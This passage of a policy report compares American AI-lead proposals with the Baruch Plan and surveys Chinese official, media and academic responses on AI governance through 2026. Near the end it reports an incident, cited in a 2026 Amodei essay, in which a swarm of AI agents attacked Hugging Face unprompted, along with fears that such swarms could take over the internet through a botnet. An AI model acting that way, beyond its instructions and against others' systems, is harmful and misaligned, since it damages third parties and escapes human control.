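The joint lab would not completely solve the problem of secret projects, though. Goldstein and Salib do not give it a monopoly on dangerous work like the one planned for the Acheson-Lilienthal board. They rely on the lab having the best people and the most computers. They propose no inspectors to look for a rival lab, and such a lab would not necessarily break the agreement.

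Dividing the compute would also require the United States to give up much of its own. If it had eleven times as much as China, as in the estimate Anthropic cites, it would have to give up about 45% of its total to divide everything equally. No American government is likely to accept that while it thinks it can win.

### The terms beside the Baruch Plan

None of the three plans for an American lead includes a sacrifice comparable to Baruch's offer to give up American bombs. Under Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans, the United States and its allies would share the benefits of AI but keep the most powerful systems. Anthropic does not promise to share the benefits.

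Baruch also spoke for his government, while the AI proposals come from private authors and companies who cannot commit anyone to share. The chip export controls are already American policy, so China is experiencing part of the first step, while the promises to share later have been made only in essays.

| Proposal | Order of obligations | Promise to the other side | Enforcement | Official status |
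|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Treaty first, then international control of uranium and plants; American bombs go last | The United States gives up its bombs and its control of atomic plants; no date | An international authority inspects; the Security Council punishes violators without a veto | Official American proposal at the United Nations |
| Situational Awareness (2024) | The United States secures a decisive lead, then offers China a deal | Peaceful benefits, noninterference and no offensive use, once an American victory is clear | The United States leads and enforces; nobody checks its own compliance | Private essays |
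| Entente strategy, Amodei (2024) | Democracies gain an advantage and restrict chips; partners join; adversaries come last | A share of the benefits for countries that accept the coalition's terms; no date for China | The coalition's military superiority and its control of the benefits | Private essay by a company's chief executive |
| *2028*, Anthropic (2026) | The United States tightens controls and extends its lead; it seeks Chinese cooperation from strength | Safety talks where possible; no share of the benefits | American export controls and action against distillation | Company policy paper; some of the controls are already in force |
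| Plan A, AI Futures Project (2026) | Both countries accept limits together; other developers catch up | Open research and time to reach the frontier, from 2029 in the scenario | Public research, verification and the threat to each side's computers | Recommendation by a private research group |
| Joint laboratory, Goldstein and Salib (2025) | Both countries contribute labs and money at the same time | The same base model and roughly equal compute, as the lab produces models | Shared staff and ownership; no inspectors | Proposal by two academics |

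## Chinese government positions on AI governance, 2023 to August 2026

Since 2023 the Chinese government has published proposals for governing AI, all addressed to the whole world. It wants the United Nations to have the central role, every country to have equal access to the technology, and restrictions on selling it to end. The proposals were a response to American policy, above all the chip export controls, rather than to essays like Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's.

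### Replies to the chip controls

In October 2022 the United States introduced export controls on chips to China. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning promptly accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and that December China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping told delegates to a political advisory conference that Western countries, led by the United States, were pursuing all-round containment of China. Chinese officials and state media use "containment" for American policies they see as meant to hold back China's development.

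Washington said it wanted to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, but the same chips train civilian models. Three weeks before the 2022 controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had also said in a speech that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain key technologies. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach 2025) describes the Biden administration as trying to delay Chinese frontier AI as much as it could. Chinese officials therefore had good grounds for saying that Washington wanted to slow China down in AI, but weaker grounds for saying that it wanted to hold back China's whole economy.

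### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips on 17 October 2023. The next day, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. His officials almost certainly began drafting the initiative before the controls were tightened, but they could have been responding to the original controls of October 2022.

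Much of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) consists of principles that few governments would dispute, such as protecting privacy, avoiding discrimination and keeping AI under human control. It does not name the United States, but several passages are plainly about American policy:

- Every country should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system".
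- Nobody should form "exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries from developing AI.
- Nobody should disrupt the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

The complaint about exclusive groups fits how Washington had enforced its controls. Washington needed the cooperation of Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes both as unwilling participants.

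By including the words "social system", Beijing rejected the kind of condition Amodei proposed a year later in his entente strategy, which tied a share of the benefits to support for democracy. Beijing also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in other countries' social systems, which is close to what Amodei meant by winning an "information war".

The initiative is much less definite on safety. China called for testing based on levels of risk and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but did not say who would do the reviewing. It proposed no limits on what anyone could build. It also asked developers to release AI on open-source terms and governments to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists. These aims conflict, because anyone can download a published model.

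China sent the text of the initiative to the UN Secretary-General five days after Xi announced it (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The initiative ends by supporting UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. No such institution existed by August 2026. The General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025, but both are only advisory.

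### The resolution and the plans of 2025

China had more success with a narrower request. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, by consensus, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity through training, technology and infrastructure. It also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing could cite against export controls. The wording was mild enough for the United States to support. Four months earlier, China had supported an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. The Chinese resolution was not binding and did not lead Washington to change its chip rules.

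The next proposals came at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Three days after President Trump launched his AI Action Plan and declared that America was going to win the AI race, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. ZNetwork, a left-wing American site, calls this an olive branch in answer to Trump's plan, but Li probably had the proposal ready and benefited from the contrast. The conference takes place every summer, and three days is very little time to design an international organisation.

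Li also warned the delegates about an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Molotov made the same charge in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The charge fits AI less well, because several American companies compete with one another and Chinese labs release capable models for free. It is more accurate for advanced chips, since Nvidia has no Chinese rival of comparable size.

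The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan covering data centres, clean power, technical standards and risk testing. The official text, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". If governments accepted this description, a country that refused to sell AI technology would be withholding something that belonged to everyone. The description suits open-source models, which any number of people can use at once. It fits advanced chips less well, because they are scarce and a chip that one company buys is not available to another.

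In September 2025 Li announced the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative at the UN. It was named after AI+, China's plan from the previous month to use AI across its industry and government. Li wanted countries to work together on this by exchanging policies, sharing solutions and agreeing on cross-border standards. According to ZNetwork, he again favoured a leading role for the UN and shared management of risks.

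### The new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, ministers and envoys of 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not part of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The ministry's account lists cooperation and governance as WAICO's aims but mentions no power to conduct inspections or punish violations.

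The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States is not among them. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that no country had formally announced its membership before that week.

Xi opened the conference the next day. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional organisations and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. China was offering these benefits without waiting to secure a lead, but they are modest. The training places come to about a thousand a year for the whole developing world, and Xi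 did not promise chips or computing power, which China itself is short of.

He listed the results of the earlier proposals: the UN had adopted the capacity-building resolution, China had followed it with its own action plan, and WAICO now existed. He cited no result for the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative beyond China's announcement of it.

Xi's criticism of Washington was milder than the wording of 2023 and did not repeat the earlier phrases about monopolies and coercive measures. He opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others, and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". A report carried by PBS linked these remarks to the American technology restrictions. Two months before, he and Trump had agreed to start official talks on AI, which may explain his restraint. *World AI Cooperation Organisation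 established in Shanghai*, a summary of Chinese commentary from the same month, still uses the harsher language, referring to American efforts to maintain "technological hegemony".

### Whether the plans serve Chinese influence

Western specialists mostly read WAICO as a bid for influence. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to adopt Chinese AI. Free Chinese models can make foreign users dependent on Chinese technology, particularly when cheap American models are lacking. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to set up such organisations, which achieved little, but she wants to see a wider range of members before she is convinced.

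The United States has made China's bid for influence over AI governance easier. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Werbach expects this attitude to increase China's influence in international organisations, but adds that those organisations may come to matter less.

Xi responds to such criticism by saying that WAICO answers "the call of the Global South" and that China is providing public goods. He also warned against creating a "new historical injustice" in AI. These arguments do not refute Schaefer, because a country can gain influence by offering something useful. But governments that cannot afford the best American models and had no part in writing the existing rules probably find them persuasive. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, points out that such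 governments make up most of the world and are the real audience for Xi's speech.

China has also imposed restrictions of its own. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and at the end of 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, though it later suspended the ban. It also blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent business, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models. Such actions are inconsistent with a principled objection to unilateral restrictions, and China may mainly object to restrictions on itself.

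### Geneva and Lima

China addressed its public documents to every country, but it also held talks on AI with the United States alone. Biden and Xi agreed to the talks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva the following May, lasted seven hours and involved about nine officials from each side, according to The Japan Times (2024).

Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). According to people familiar with the talks cited in The Economist, China sent political officials, while Washington sent technical experts and security officials, and the Chinese refused to discuss safety unless the United States first lifted its chip controls (*America and China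 are weighing co-operation and competition*, 2026).

These accounts seem to come largely from the American side. The official Chinese summary confirms part of them, saying that China took a stern position on American restrictions and suppression in AI. It does not confirm that China made lifting the controls a condition for any discussion of safety.

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap". This is the view of an American official who negotiated with them, not a Chinese statement. His other explanation was that Chinese officials expected AI to spread through their industries and found the idea of systems escaping human control abstract. He thought that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, privately accepted that the two countries had to cooperate, but felt less urgency than the Americans did.

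In Lima in November 2024, six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI.

Beijing agreed to this American proposal for restraint, so it does not see every such proposal as a trap. But it gave up very little by agreeing. The statement applied equally to both countries from the first day, provided for no inspectors, left China free to develop any model it liked and did nothing to preserve the American lead. Beijing's consent therefore does not show that it would accept limits on frontier AI.

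The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from general release. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

By then Chinese leaders were speaking about safety differently. Arcesati says Xi's Shanghai speech was the first in which Xi is known to have mentioned the risk of losing control of AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks the risks of the most capable models seemed remote to Beijing while Chinese models lagged, and less remote as those models approached the frontier. Arcesati is more cautious, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology.

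### The report that China had proposed a pause

In May 2026 The Economist also reported that Chinese diplomats had "floated the idea of 'pausing' AI development". This is the earliest source found for the claim, which takes up part of one sentence. The magazine named no diplomat, date or meeting, and did not say how long a pause would last or who would have to observe it.

The official Chinese statement closest to a call for a pause is from July 2023, when Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, presented five principles for AI to the Security Council. China Daily (2023) reports him as saying that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang meant the ability to shut down a dangerous system, whereas a pause would require governments to stop developing new systems for a time, including ones that were working as intended.

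The Economist may have been referring to a more recent event, held at the US Capitol in late April 2026, which it describes just before the claim. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, called there for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI development, but neither is a diplomat. Chinese diplomats could also have suggested a pause in private, as governments often do with ideas they are not ready to defend in public.

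No official text supports the report, however. The 2023 initiative does not propose a pause, and in Shanghai Xi urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to develop AI. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026). He was arguing against an American pause, so his remark is poor evidence of what Beijing would do.

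### Beside Gromyko's proposal

Gromyko responded to the Baruch Plan in 1946 by proposing a convention open to all countries, and Beijing has likewise responded to American AI policy with plans meant for all countries. Moscow and Beijing both accused Washington of protecting a monopoly and, at least at first, offered no way to verify that states were complying.

But the Soviet and Chinese aims are nearly opposite. Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs, and his plan would have ended the American lead by taking the weapon away from everyone. Beijing has not asked American companies to delete their models or stop training new ones. It wants to be able to buy the chips and use the technology, which would reduce the American lead by letting other countries catch up.

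Beijing's demand that Washington lift its chip controls is in one respect easier to accept than Gromyko's draft, because American companies would keep what they have and sell more chips, but it is also harder to reverse. The United States could have resumed making bombs after accepting Gromyko's draft. If it lifted the chip controls, it could later stop further sales, but the chips already in China would keep working.

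The two governments also wanted different forums. Moscow relied on its veto in the Security Council, while Beijing prefers bodies that all UN members can join. Most members are now developing countries, and Beijing can expect much more support from the membership than Moscow had. This preference is closer to China's 1963 call for a conference of all countries than to anything Gromyko proposed. China has also acted outside the UN when that suited it, founding WAICO as a separate organisation that began without the United States.

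The Soviet and Chinese positions are most alike in the order of steps. Gromyko wanted the ban on atomic weapons first and control afterwards. If The Economist's sources are right about Geneva, the Chinese delegation wanted the chip controls lifted first and safety talks afterwards. In both cases the leading country would have given up part of its advantage before learning what it would get in return. But Beijing held to this order less firmly than Moscow did. In May 2026 it agreed to a dialogue on AI while Washington still restricted the sale of advanced chips.

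## How Chinese scholars and media read American AI strategy

Chinese journalists and scholars discuss American AI strategy in more detail than official documents do, and they sometimes name the Western text they are responding to. Up to August 2026, they wrote mostly about chip controls, the race to superintelligence and the dangers both countries face. Few seem to have written about the promise to share the benefits of AI later.

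### Chinese coverage of four Western essays

A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) analysed 61 primary sources from mainland China for AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). They discussed four essays:

- *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter one another from building superintelligence
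- *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about an American-Chinese race
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI

The sources include AI news accounts on the messaging app WeChat, financial news sites, and threads on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The fellow does not explain the search method, so it is hard to know how well the sources represent Chinese media.

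*AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology* each attracted more than 20 articles, *Situational Awareness* 13 and *Superintelligence Strategy* six. Some of the interest in Aschenbrenner came a year late, when his hedge fund's returns made news. Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The fellow estimates that coverage of the two most popular essays probably reached over a million readers, and that coverage of the other two probably reached hundreds of thousands.

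State-affiliated outlets took little part. The Paper, a state-owned news site, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. All four essays appear to be freely accessible in China. The fellow infers that the government is not promoting any coherent account of transformative AI, which leaves room for Western ideas to spread.

The fellow classified 85% of the sources, or about 52, as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay. The fellow calls the coverage serious and sympathetic, and some of it was. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he is a prominent supporter of the chip export controls. But a neutral summary is not a sign of sympathy, because a journalist may summarise a frightening essay faithfully to attract readers.

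Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, and most of those did so in passing. The figure was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for *The Adolescence of Technology*. There were only roughly 20 articles on each, about twelve and four of which mentioned the competition, so a handful of articles could change the gap noticeably. Part of the gap may also be due to the essays' content, since *AI 2027* describes a race between the two countries and is hard to summarise without mentioning China, while a summary of Amodei's essay can leave China out and still cover most of the risks he describes.

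Some publishers changed or removed passages about China:

- Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. It kept his general warning about authoritarian misuse.
- A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".
- The outlet 硅星GenAI wrote of "misuse for seizing power" in general, where Amodei had named the Chinese government.
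- AI Era published a shortened timeline of *AI 2027* that left out everything about China.

### What the cuts do to the evidence

The fellow thinks editors and contributors probably made these cuts on their own initiative, since anyone in China can read the originals and some articles openly discuss the passages about China. Editors may also have thought their readers cared more about new technology than geopolitics.

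Self-censorship makes omissions hard to interpret. An editor who removes Amodei's attack on the Party may agree with it, resent it or want to stay in business. Many readers also saw an altered version of Amodei's essay. This is a serious problem for studying reactions to lead-then-share proposals, because editors are most likely to cut the passages about China. Aschenbrenner's offer to China appears in a chapter about defeating China, and the study does not report how many of the 13 articles on his essay mentioned the offer.

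The pressure also pushes authors mostly toward the official line. A Chinese author can safely accuse Washington of hegemony or call for cooperation with it, because Chinese officials do both. It would be much riskier to argue that the world would be safer if democracies led in AI, or that the Party might misuse superintelligence. Published writing therefore probably overstates how many Chinese experts reject American strategy, though nobody knows by how much. Remarks that admit a Chinese weakness or go beyond the official line are more informative, because an author has less reason to make them insincerely.

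### Attacks on Anthropic

State media were far less neutral about Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, in which the company asked Washington to tighten its chip controls and extend the American lead. Within a week, Tang Zhexiao and Hu Dingkun responded in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry. In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (2026), they called the paper's claims "essentially aimed at safeguarding its own commercial interests". Tang and Hu are journalists, not policymakers, but officials are unlikely to have objected to their article.

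Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a longer article by the newspaper's staff, attributes three motives to Anthropic: to look superior by portraying Chinese AI as dependent on American chips and copied models, to use Washington against its competitors, and to sell more abroad with government help. The staff cite a price analysis as evidence of commercial anxiety. Generating 50 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) reportedly costs two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with comparable OpenAI models, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. The staff advise Anthropic to cut its prices instead of hiring geopolitical analysts for up to $295,000 a year.

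Anthropic's commercial interest does not make its arguments wrong, and the staff explicitly set aside the merits of its proposals. They do not discuss its claim that close competition would weaken safety or its hope that a larger lead would help Washington negotiate.

They also leave out what Anthropic feared most, an outcome it called "authoritarian AI leadership" in a phrase ChinAI quotes. In their summary of Anthropic's bad scenario, the two countries are roughly equal and China's skill at applying AI shifts the balance towards Beijing. The article was hostile and appeared in a government newspaper, yet it omitted the criticism of China's political system, as the friendly summaries of Amodei had done.

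On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, published an article about Amodei himself. The article opens with his hopes that AI will cure most diseases and end poverty, then asks how his company, convinced that it was saving humanity, came to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". It also cites a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent.

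Those hopes come from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the opening does not mention that essay's entente strategy. One search found no Chinese articles about the strategy, which is weak evidence that none exist, especially since his later essay received so much attention.

### Controls and safety rules as containment

The view that American technology policy is meant to contain China is common well beyond government newspapers. In August 2026 Guancha.cn, a nationalist news site, interviewed Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. The introduction to the interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), describes a campaign to "hem in" Chinese high-tech industry that began in Trump's first term with restrictions on Huawei. According to the introduction, Biden intensified the campaign with his "small yard, high fence"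 controls, and the second Trump administration has considered banning Chinese models. This is the site's view and not necessarily Cai's.

Some authors extend the suspicion from chip controls to safety rules. Zhu and Su (2023) wrote in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a report on military AI for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, that developed countries, such as the United States and those in Europe, use "soft rules" to build their own advantage. Soft rules are non-binding standards of good practice for developing and using weapons. The centre has good contacts with officials, but evidently not all its writers are close to policy. Zhu Rongsheng was an invited expert there, and Su Shi was an undergraduate in architectural engineering at another university.

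This suspicion does not always lead authors to reject cooperation. Lu Chuanying is a professor and vice dean at Tongji University in Shanghai, where Cai Yue also works. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025) describe an American policy centred on national security that relies on increasingly systematic sanctions and reorganised alliances. They still see considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, technical standards and preventing the spread of intelligent weapons.

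### Chinese objections to the nuclear comparison

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reject the kind of nuclear comparison that Aschenbrenner and Amodei made. The title of their 2025 article, *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, means roughly "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy". Su also works at a Shanghai centre that evaluates innovation policy, and a national research fund supported their work.

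They argue that nuclear technology came from secret laboratories, has a limited range of uses and needs scarce materials and large plants that governments can watch. AI developers depend much more on open-source work, and people find new uses for AI as it spreads. Nuclear regulators know what they are looking for but may not know where it is, whereas neither regulators nor developers can predict all the dangers of AI. A central authority with strict controls therefore suits nuclear technology better than AI, and applying such controls to AI could widen the gap between countries with AI and those without.

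Su and Jia also object to treating US-China relations as a new Cold War. The two Cold War blocs had few economic ties, while the American and Chinese economies depend heavily on each other. Su and Jia accuse American hawks of promoting the comparison to win domestic support for a tougher policy towards China.

Their warning most relevant to lead-then-share proposals is that AI rules modelled on nuclear controls would remind countries of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted latecomers. Governments would then have a reason to develop AI as fast as possible before the rules took effect. Chinese readers know how valuable this can be, because China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, before the treaty's cutoff for recognised nuclear-weapon states.

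Su and Jia cite the American framework of January 2025 as a current example of Cold War thinking. It restricted exports of advanced chips, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and cloud services. They call it an attempt to build a technological blockade, and expect such measures to speed up China's development of its own technology. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025 but kept other controls.

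Su and Jia are right that governments cannot lock up published software. Their argument is less persuasive for the largest models, which need huge numbers of advanced chips. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, an American organisation, also opposes broad chip controls, but he acknowledges in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that most Chinese models are designed to run on Nvidia's chips. For now, chips give Washington something to control, as uranium did in 1946.

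Su and Jia do not mention the Baruch Plan. Four searches in Chinese and English found no Chinese author who compares it with American AI strategy. So few searches could easily have missed an article, but Chinese authors may also prefer other examples because the Nationalist government voted for the American plan in 1946, whereas the People's Republic was itself the latecomer in 1963.

Graylin comes closer to the comparison, although he is not writing from China. He argues that an American lead in AI would not last, pointing out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Molotov had told the General Assembly much the same about the bomb.

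### The case for treating the danger as shared

Xue Lan, a government adviser, and Yi Zeng, the head of the Beijing safety institute, are the best-known Chinese advocates of cooperation on AI risk. In April 2026 they joined a panel on existential risk from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted at the US Capitol. According to AI Frontiers, a prominent Chinese commentary that appeared on several sites stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. The nuclear comparison can therefore also reach Chinese readers as an argument for cooperation.

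Safety-minded experts in China have gained some institutional influence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied how these experts built the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but was still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

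The Tsinghua centre makes the case for cooperation at greater length. It has held 14 rounds of talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. These are Track 2 talks, meaning that the participants are experts who do not represent their governments. After Trump and Xi agreed to an official dialogue, the centre published a collection of essays, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

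Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argues that neither country can manage AI-assisted cyber attacks or biological weapons alone. She also worries that as AI systems become harder to understand, a government might mistake another country's technical failure for an attack. She proposes channels for reporting serious incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. She asks Washington to stop viewing every part of AI governance as technological containment or ideological competition, but does not make lifting the chip controls a condition for talks. Her position is softer than the one American sources attributed to the Chinese delegation in Geneva.

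Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, wants the two countries to regard each other as "co-risk bearers". The dangers he says they share include losing control of advanced AI. He proposes inviting Britain, France and Russia to join the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. But he thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and he expects that secrecy and difficulty verifying compliance will prevent deeper military agreements in the near term. None of his proposals would limit the size or power of Chinese models.

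Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, is more pessimistic in the same collection. He expects neither country to give up a military advantage in AI voluntarily, and warns that both could "win the race but lose security". He adds that both hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favour, not merely to preserve the status quo. He includes China in this, although Beijing says it does not seek an AI arms race.

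Qi also writes that if a large lead in AI helped the stronger country find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces, the rival might fear losing them before it could retaliate. It would then face a "use it or lose it" choice in a crisis. Aschenbrenner treats a similar ability to disarm China as a source of American leverage, but Qi's argument implies that it would give China a reason to resist long before anyone made it an offer.

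An earlier article, *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"; Qi, 2025), helps explain why shared danger may not be enough to produce an agreement. It sorts relations between countries on AI by how serious a risk is and how easily people can identify it. When governments disagree about how serious a risk is, they also differ in how much they want to cooperate and which precautions they take. The 2024 Geneva talks fit this description, if the American accounts are accurate.

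### Doubts about a decisive lead

Lead-then-share proposals appeal most to people who believe that a short lead in AI will decide the balance of power. Some Chinese scholars doubt that it will. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly mention the concept of AGI. He says the American approach concentrates resources on ever more capable models, while the Chinese approach builds computing networks and spreads AI through the economy. He sees risks in both. He considers the Chinese approach more stable but expensive to coordinate, and he thinks nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough.

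Di Dongsheng, a professor and deputy dean at Renmin University in Beijing, has frequent exchanges with officials at the foreign ministry, the industry ministry and China's main planning agency. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay published in a university journal in September 2025, he compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality. He suspects that the decisive moment in that pursuit may never arrive, and expects the AI investment bubble to burst by 2030.

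He argues that American chip controls were meant to choke China's development but led it to build its own supply chain. He thinks the contest over chips has reached a stalemate and that China will probably go on the offensive within five years. He admits that the United States is still slightly ahead in AI and that high salaries there attract China's best researchers. His confidence in Chinese algorithms is less credible because it rests partly on a supposed ethnic talent for mathematics.

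Di expects the winner between China and the United States to be the country whose AI reaches the more than six billion people who live outside both. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, from household robots to military systems, and to sell it "even at a loss if necessary". He recommends a "land-grabbing" mentality and likens offering free Chinese models to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. His proposal closely resembles Anthropic's advice to promote American AI abroad.

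Di is writing for Chinese readers and is blunter than Xi, who described Chinese AI assistance as a public good. His essay supports the Western suspicion that influence is one of the aims, but it does not show that he persuaded anyone in government. China had proposed WAICO two months earlier, so he may have been explaining an existing policy.

If Chinese leaders share Di's view, better terms would not make Aschenbrenner's proposal much more attractive to them. Washington would be asking them to give something up for protection against a defeat they did not expect, and they could reasonably prefer to wait.

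### What published writing can reveal about leaders

This material is worth reading because it may both signal and influence Chinese policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that leading Chinese scientists' public comments offer clues to future policy, partly because Beijing does not fully control the institutions they work in. Sheehan's research on Chinese regulation, which AI Frontiers cites, describes how academics, journalists and company researchers study foreign debates and use what they learn to help shape rules. Officials can therefore easily encounter and use arguments that appear in Chinese journals.

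Chinese leaders can draw on several incompatible arguments. A leader who wanted to reject an American offer could cite Science and Technology Daily on commercial motives, Su and Jia on the unfairness of nuclear rules, or Di on the prospect of winning without a deal. A leader who wanted to accept limits could cite Xiao on shared danger. None of these writers sits in the Politburo, the small group of senior Party leaders, or reports what its members think. Even for an adviser as well connected as Xue, we can conclude only that the leadership tolerates his view and may have heard it.

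The Soviet record suggests how far published objections can differ from private reasons. Gromyko probably did fear an American-run authority, as he said publicly, but the Soviet speeches of 1946 did not reveal Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb. Historians could later check the speeches against Stalin's files. No such files are available for China's AI policy, and the published articles could contain sincere objections without revealing a decision the leadership has already made.

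## Beijing's answer to the slowdown essay and the talks that followed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay asking the leading AI companies to slow down. Under its plan, the leading side would restrain itself and also try to keep China behind. Chinese officials, newspapers and academics responded within days.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting slower AI development. AI systems had begun helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. It also alarmed him that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

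He did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had. His plan had three steps, which he said did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives a team of independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
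- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei hoped a slowdown would gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his view that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down further, Amodei expected the Chinese projects to pull ahead and run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, he thought they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

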